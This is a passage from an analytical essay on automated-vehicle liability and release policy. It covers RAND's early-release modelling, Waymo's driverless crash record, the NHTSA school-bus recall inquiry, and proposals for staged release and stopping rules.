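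In the Tempe case, the court could have compared the automated driving system with a careful driver, who would have slowed for a woman pushing a bicycle across a lit road. That would have established Uber's responsibility for the driving and left the operator's conduct as a separate matter.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a person and the vehicle share the driving, as Widen and Koopman acknowledge in *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023). Because a person cannot take over instantly, Widen and Koopman would not let a manufacturer transfer the blame by handing back control just before a crash, without giving the person a reasonable opportunity to respond. This rule resembles Britain's transition period, but it would apply to compensation as well as to criminal offences. It would do less to settle a case like McGee's, in which the human was pressing the accelerator.

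The main objection is that courts would judge the computer one crash at a time, although its benefit is a lower crash rate over many trips. Suppose human drivers negligently cause 1,000 crashes in a city each year. Automated vehicles replace those drivers and cause 300, including 100 that almost any person would have avoided. The manufacturers would have to pay for all 300 and would receive nothing for reducing the total by 700. If the cost discouraged them from selling the vehicles, more people would be hurt.

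Human drivers don't receive credit for crashes they avoid either. Someone with twenty years of careful driving still has to compensate the cyclist they hit. If crashes fall from 1,000 to 300 and the average cost of each stays the same, the total bill falls by 70 per cent, and manufacturers can include it in the price of a car or a ride. The objection is stronger if juries award far more against a large company than against a motorist, because a few verdicts the size of Benavides could cancel the saving. That would justify limiting punitive damages, as Florida's three-times rule does, but not leaving the victim of a car's bad driving without a simple claim.

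## Should release wait for proof, or can the proof come from the road?

The best-known argument for releasing automated vehicles early comes from *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves for the research organisation RAND. A year earlier, Kalra and Paddock had calculated that proving a low death rate would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. *The Enemy of Good* estimated how many people would die on the roads if release were delayed until the vehicles were better.

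The argument has three premises:

1. Human drivers kill a great many people, including more than 37,000 on American roads in 2016.
2. Automated vehicles become safer through experience on the road, and a large fleet gathers experience faster than a small one.
3. Delay therefore costs lives, because people go on driving in the meantime and the vehicles improve more slowly.

Supporters of early release argue that vehicles should go on sale once they are modestly safer than the average human driver. Kalra and Groves took "modestly" to mean 10 per cent safer, and compared that policy with waiting until vehicles were 75 or 90 per cent safer. They ran 500 scenarios with different assumptions about how quickly the vehicles would improve and how quickly people would buy them. In the long term, waiting never saved lives. At best it made little difference, and at worst it led to more than half a million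 additional deaths.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Nearly perfect (about 90% better) by | 2035 | 2040 |
| 80% of all travel by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

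RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a developer of automated vehicles, and said that this had not influenced the report.

### Where the saved lives come from

A rough reconstruction shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose that 37,000 people a year would die without automated vehicles, that the vehicles' share of travel grows steadily, and that their safety improves steadily from 10 to 90 per cent between 2020 and 2035. Then:

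lives saved per year = 37,000 × share of travel × safety improvement

In 2030 the share is 20 per cent and the improvement about 63 per cent, which saves roughly 4,700 lives. By 2070, the early release saves about 780,000 lives in total and the late release about 400,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's, mainly because RAND expected travel to grow, but the ratio of early to late is nearly the same.

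Only about 50,000 of the 780,000 lives are saved before 2035, so the total would change little if the first cars were only as safe as people rather than 10 per cent safer. The gain comes from having nearly perfect cars in wide use sooner. If developers could reach that standard by 2025 without selling any cars, and buyers then adopted them as quickly as in the late-release scenario, waiting those five years would save about 800,000 lives, slightly more than releasing at once.

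Kalra and Groves called it implausible that automated vehicles would improve so rapidly without widespread deployment. Much of their case for early release depends on that judgement. Their model cannot test it, because the user enters the rate of improvement as an assumption.

### Does learning need public roads?

There is good reason to think that some of the proof comes from the road. Koopman and Wagner imagine a developer who has collected 100 million miles of road data. An event that happens on average once in 100 million miles has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in that data. If there are 1,000 different kinds of event this rare, the developer will have missed about 370 of them. Once the cars are in service, they will meet one of those 370 about every 270,000 miles. Simulation helps with such events only if somebody thinks of them and adds them.

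However, a developer can gather road experience without selling cars or removing the operator. Google's project, which became Waymo, started in 2009, and its driverless service opened to the public in 2020. In those eleven years, the project gathered experience partly on public roads, with people ready to take over. This approach is a real alternative to RAND's early release, although it is slower and also puts the public at risk, as the crash in Tempe showed.

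Driving more miles also does not improve a car by itself. Somebody has to notice each error, find its cause, correct it and check that the correction works. A fleet ten times larger will encounter ten times as many rare events, but an engineering team that is already behind will not correct the resulting errors ten times faster.

### Who can tell that a car is 10 per cent safer?

The argument also assumes that a regulator knows how safe a vehicle is on the day of release. Koopman and Wagner point out that *The Enemy of Good* treats safety at release as perfectly known. RAND itself acknowledged that there was no accepted method for telling whether an automated car was safer than a human driver.

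An 80 per cent chance of demonstrating a 10 per cent lower death rate would take about 51 billion miles of driving, by Kalra and Paddock's method. Nobody can drive that far before release, so no regulator could apply the 10 per cent policy to deaths as written. In practice, the choice is whether to release a car that its developer believes is safer but that may not be.

Ten per cent better than average is also a low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers. A car that only matches that average is "somewhere between drunk and sober" (Goodall, 2021).

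### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars have now driven enough miles without a driver to test whether they were safer than human drivers. Through June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes its crash counts alongside estimates of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its counts include every crash involving a Waymo car, whoever was at fault. The confidence intervals account for chance in Waymo's crash counts but not for uncertainty in the human figures.

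| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Waymo rate per million miles (95% interval) | Human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | 95% (85 to 99%) |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79 to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77 to 85%) |

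The largest difference was at junctions, where 15 crashes caused injuries instead of an expected 404. The improvement was smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 instead of an expected 169. Waymo's car may often have been the one in front. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied the more severe rear-end crashes involving driverless vehicles from several companies and found that the driverless vehicle struck the other vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times it was struck.

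Waymo's own researchers produced these comparisons using methods from their peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which was published in 2025 and covers 56.7 million miles. The best independent check is IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). IIHS researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers. Allowing only for chance variation in those 64 crashes, the reduction could range from roughly 59 to 75 per cent. The rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and it was 4 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

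There are several reasons not to read too much into these figures:

- They leave out motorways. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that these account for 22 per cent of human drivers' police-reported crashes. None of Waymo's five areas has much snow.
- Driverless cars are often empty, so fewer people are there to be hurt. In Jang's sample, 28 per cent of the more severe driverless crashes caused an injury, but 44 per cent did when the car had passengers. Scaling Waymo's injury rate up in the same proportion gives 1.04 per million miles, still 72 per cent below the human rate.
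- The comparison is with all human drivers in those areas, including drunk ones and those in old cars. Waymo says it cannot calculate a rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how far they drive.
- The figures combine many versions of the software, so a new version could be worse without much effect on the total.
- Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries, and its total mileage is still slightly less than the 275 million death-free miles needed to show a rate below the national average.

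Waymo has far fewer injury claims than human drivers, and the age of the humans' cars makes little difference. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, analysed insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

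None of these limits could plausibly explain such a large gap. On city streets in its service areas, Waymo's fleet injures far fewer people than human drivers would. This is weaker evidence for early release than it may seem, because Waymo did not release vehicles that were only 10 per cent better than human drivers and hope they would improve. Waymo says it decides whether to release software based on a safety case, then uses the crash record to check that judgement. The record also doesn't show how safe other companies' vehicles are. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily and the others do not, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any of them. If proof is to come from the road, regulators have to require companies to report the figures needed.

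### The school buses

Waymo's crash record does not capture every kind of dangerous driving. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car going around a stopped school bus that had its lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo traced a fault to its August software release. It recalled the cars in December and told NHTSA that every affected car had received the correction by 17 November.

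On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new recall query to investigate whether the correction had worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). NHTSA opened it because "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after the correction was supposedly complete, according to the agency's filing (reported in Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026).

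NHTSA has not concluded that the correction failed. The later incidents may have other causes, such as the remote agent's wrong answer in Austin in January 2026. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches the violation.

Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its*, so the violations add no crashes to the table above. A fleet can injure 82 per cent fewer people than human drivers and still keep breaking a rule that protects children crossing the road. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the safety engineer Koopman calls a reduction in net statistical harm "only the starting point" for deciding whether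 a vehicle is safe enough.

### Would a test have found the fault?

A test before the August release could probably have found the fault, since Thorn and colleagues' sample procedures already covered a stopped school bus. But the faulty software could make a car that had already stopped for the bus drive on while the lights were still flashing, so the car would have passed a test that ended when it stopped. The tester would have had to keep the bus there, with children boarding, for as long as a real stop takes.

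The number of runs would also have mattered. If the fault appeared in one encounter in ten, 29 simulated encounters would have had a 95 per cent chance of showing it. If it appeared in one in a hundred, the same chance would have required 299. A company that simulates traffic on a large scale could easily run either number, but it would need to repeat the test for every release. The Michigan competency test has no school bus, so it would have missed the fault.

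A software test would not have caught the remote agent's mistake in January. Catching it would have required testing the whole service, with the car sending its question and a real agent answering under normal working conditions.

The school-bus case is therefore a poor example of something developers can learn only from the public road, because the hazard was predictable. Waymo's field monitoring did find the first known case about a month after the release, much faster than waiting for a crash, but the hazard exposed children getting on and off a bus.

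### Risks to people who did not choose them

Passengers choose to ride in an automated taxi, but the pedestrians and cyclists who encounter it have not consented to its presence and usually get no direct benefit from the trip. People also never consented individually to sharing the road with learner drivers or new models of ordinary car, so individual consent cannot be a general requirement for using a street. The lack of consent is a stronger objection where the public as a whole had little say, as in Texas during the years when driverless services needed no state approval.

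Harm can also move from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city would kill 60 people in cars and 40 pedestrians each year, and automated vehicles would kill 20 and 50. Total deaths fall from 100 to 70, but pedestrians are in more danger. RAND counts all deaths together, so this shift could not be seen in its totals.

Waymo's data show no such shift in injuries so far. Its cars were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with an expected 65. Another company's cars could have a different pattern, as Autoware's uneven results with pedestrians suggest.

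Families for Safe Streets, an American campaign group, has proposed a rule to prevent such trade-offs. An automated vehicle would have to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and no worse than them in any of its operational design domains (Conner, 2026, *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*). An independent body would certify this before release, as in aviation.

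The second half of the rule is easier to defend than the first. By the figures above, Waymo is about 19 times safer for serious injuries but only 5.6 times safer for injuries of any kind, so whether it passes depends on which outcome the regulator picks. If it failed, the rule would remove cars that injure far fewer people than the drivers who would replace them. A regulator would also find it hard to prove "never worse" for each domain before release, since even Waymo's early results in Austin included too few crashes to support firm conclusions.

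### What an early disaster could cost

Kalra thought the right standard for release was probably somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect. She did not recommend releasing cars as soon as they beat the average driver, and warned that a backlash after one crash could "grind the industry to a halt".

In the rough reconstruction, starting the whole process one year later leads to about 27,000 more deaths by 2070, while a ten-year halt near the beginning leads to about 270,000 more. Delaying release by a year to gather better evidence would therefore save lives overall if it lowered the chance of such a halt by more than 10 percentage points.

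Experience so far suggests that halts are shorter and more local than Kalra feared. After the Tempe crash, Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after a crash in 2023, but Waymo's service kept growing. Neither crash stopped the whole industry, but both fleets were small, and the public might react differently if one faulty update killed several people in a week.

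### Is the public taking part in an experiment?

Eriksson's *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026) argues that European regulators have already chosen to let the proof come from the road. He examines Regulation 2022/1426, which covers EU type approval for fully automated vehicles, starting from the problem that nobody can fully inspect how such a system will behave. This is partly because the software is opaque and companies keep information to themselves. Eriksson adds that some behaviour emerges only when the vehicle interacts with an open physical environment.

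He finds that the regulation deals with this in three ways. It confines the vehicle to an operational design domain, tests the whole system's behaviour in scenarios instead of examining how each component works, and relies on road testing and monitoring after release. He argues that relying on the road in this way removes the boundary between testing a vehicle and deploying it. In his view, the approval process never resolves the uncertainty, and the public become subjects in a "continuously extended laboratory".

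If it takes hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a low death rate, an authority that approves a vehicle before then is accepting some uncertainty on the public's behalf. Ordinary cars also go on sale with faults that are discovered only through complaints and recalls, and medicines go on sale with side effects that trials did not detect. If 3,000 patients take a new drug in trials and none suffers a particular side effect, regulators can be 95 per cent confident only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000 people. They approve the drug and watch for rarer effects among the millions who take it later.

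The comparison with medicine supports Eriksson's critics less than it seems to. Patients in a drug trial give informed consent, and those who take the drug later hope to benefit themselves. Large trials usually have a comparison group and an independent committee that can stop them early. The drug also stays the same after approval, whereas a car's software may change every few weeks. If the public are taking part in an experiment, they should at least get the protections that make experiments acceptable, such as a limit on the number of people exposed, published results, and someone outside the company who can end it.

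### Releasing in stages

Limiting a fleet's size or area reduces the harm an undiscovered fault can do. Suppose a fault kills someone every 10 million miles, about nine times as often as human drivers do. A hundred cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would cause one death every two years on average, and 3,000 cars would cause 15 a year.

American law already caps commercial exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year. The industry once sought a much higher limit, and RAND describes proposals to raise it immediately to 100,000 or to raise it gradually. But these caps apply only to cars that lack some required equipment, and they do not depend on how well the cars drive.

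A better scheme would tie each increase to evidence. The table uses injury rates for human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates, the national death rate, and an assumed 25,000 miles per car in six months.

| To show a rate below the human one for | Miles without such a crash | Cars needed for six months |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.8 million | 32 |
| Serious injury | 14 million | 570 |
| Death | 275 million | 11,000 |

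A company could start with a few dozen cars, expand to several hundred if they caused no injuries, and expand again if those caused no serious ones. At each stage, the evidence already gathered would limit how dangerous the larger fleet was likely to be. But requiring no injuries is too strict, because a fleet as good as Waymo's would have only about a 59 per cent chance of completing the first stage without one. A practical scheme would allow a few injury crashes and require more miles. It would also need a rule for software updates, since a major change could make the earlier miles much less relevant.

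### When to stop

Staged release needs a stopping rule, which sets out in advance what would make the company or the regulator suspend the service. Without one, a company that has invested heavily can explain away incidents one by one.

A rule that counts only crashes would work poorly. Over 14 million miles, human drivers would have about three crashes with serious injuries. If the regulator suspended any fleet that had seven or more over that distance, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would be suspended by chance about 3 per cent of the time, which seems acceptable. But a fleet twice as dangerous would escape suspension about 61 per cent of the time, and one three times as dangerous about 21 per cent. A lower limit would catch dangerous fleets more often, but it would also suspend safe ones more often.

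Incidents that happen more often than crashes give an earlier warning. In the school-bus case, a rule could have required the fleet to stay off school-bus routes while the buses were running if a car passed a stopped bus after the company had declared the fault corrected. The restriction would have lasted until an outside assessor had tested a new correction, and most of the service could have continued in the meantime. A narrow rule like this is also easier to enforce than a complete shutdown, which regulators may hesitate to order when the fleet has a good crash record.

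### Koopman and Wagner's criterion

Koopman and Wagner try to combine evidence from before and after release in a single decision, which they call "positive trust balance". They begin from a circular problem. Only large-scale use can remove the uncertainty about a vehicle's safety, but the uncertainty is a reason not to allow large-scale use. Their answer is to require a reasonable expectation that the vehicle will be safe enough, while accepting that the evidence is too thin for high confidence. Four things have to support that expectation:

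- as much analysis, simulation and testing as is reasonably practicable
- sound engineering, including established safety standards for the conventional parts of the software
- feedback from operation, with a commitment to act on it
- a safety culture that makes the company likely to do all this honestly

The feedback requirement is stricter than that of an ordinary recall system, which may wait for a clear pattern of accidents. A developer would have to respond to every incident, including near misses, and track measures linked to particular claims in its safety case. If the safety case includes the claim that the car stays stopped for a school bus, a single violation shows that something in the case is wrong. Near misses are usually much more common than crashes, so correcting their causes can build confidence faster than waiting for crashes to accumulate.

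Koopman and Wagner also say that a company may not set a low standard for release on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs. Their position therefore differs from the simplest argument for early release, that faster learning justifies a vehicle's early mistakes. They accept small pilot services only if the company already expects the vehicle to be safe enough for that scale.

The criterion's weakness is that much of it depends on judgement. "Reasonably practicable" has no numerical threshold, and an outsider cannot easily measure a safety culture. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had cameras in its cars, but supervisors seldom watched the recordings. A regulator using the criterion would need to examine what a company did about its last fifty incidents, how long each correction took and whether the problem came back.

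A developer that relies on feedback to justify release has to show that its feedback works, so NHTSA's inquiry into how Waymo's cars behave around school buses matters more than the absence of collisions would suggest. Waymo's monitoring detected the fault, but the cars kept running for about six weeks before the correction began to reach them, and violations continued after the rollout was complete. If NHTSA finds that the correction was inadequate, that will also weaken the case for releasing Waymo's next version.
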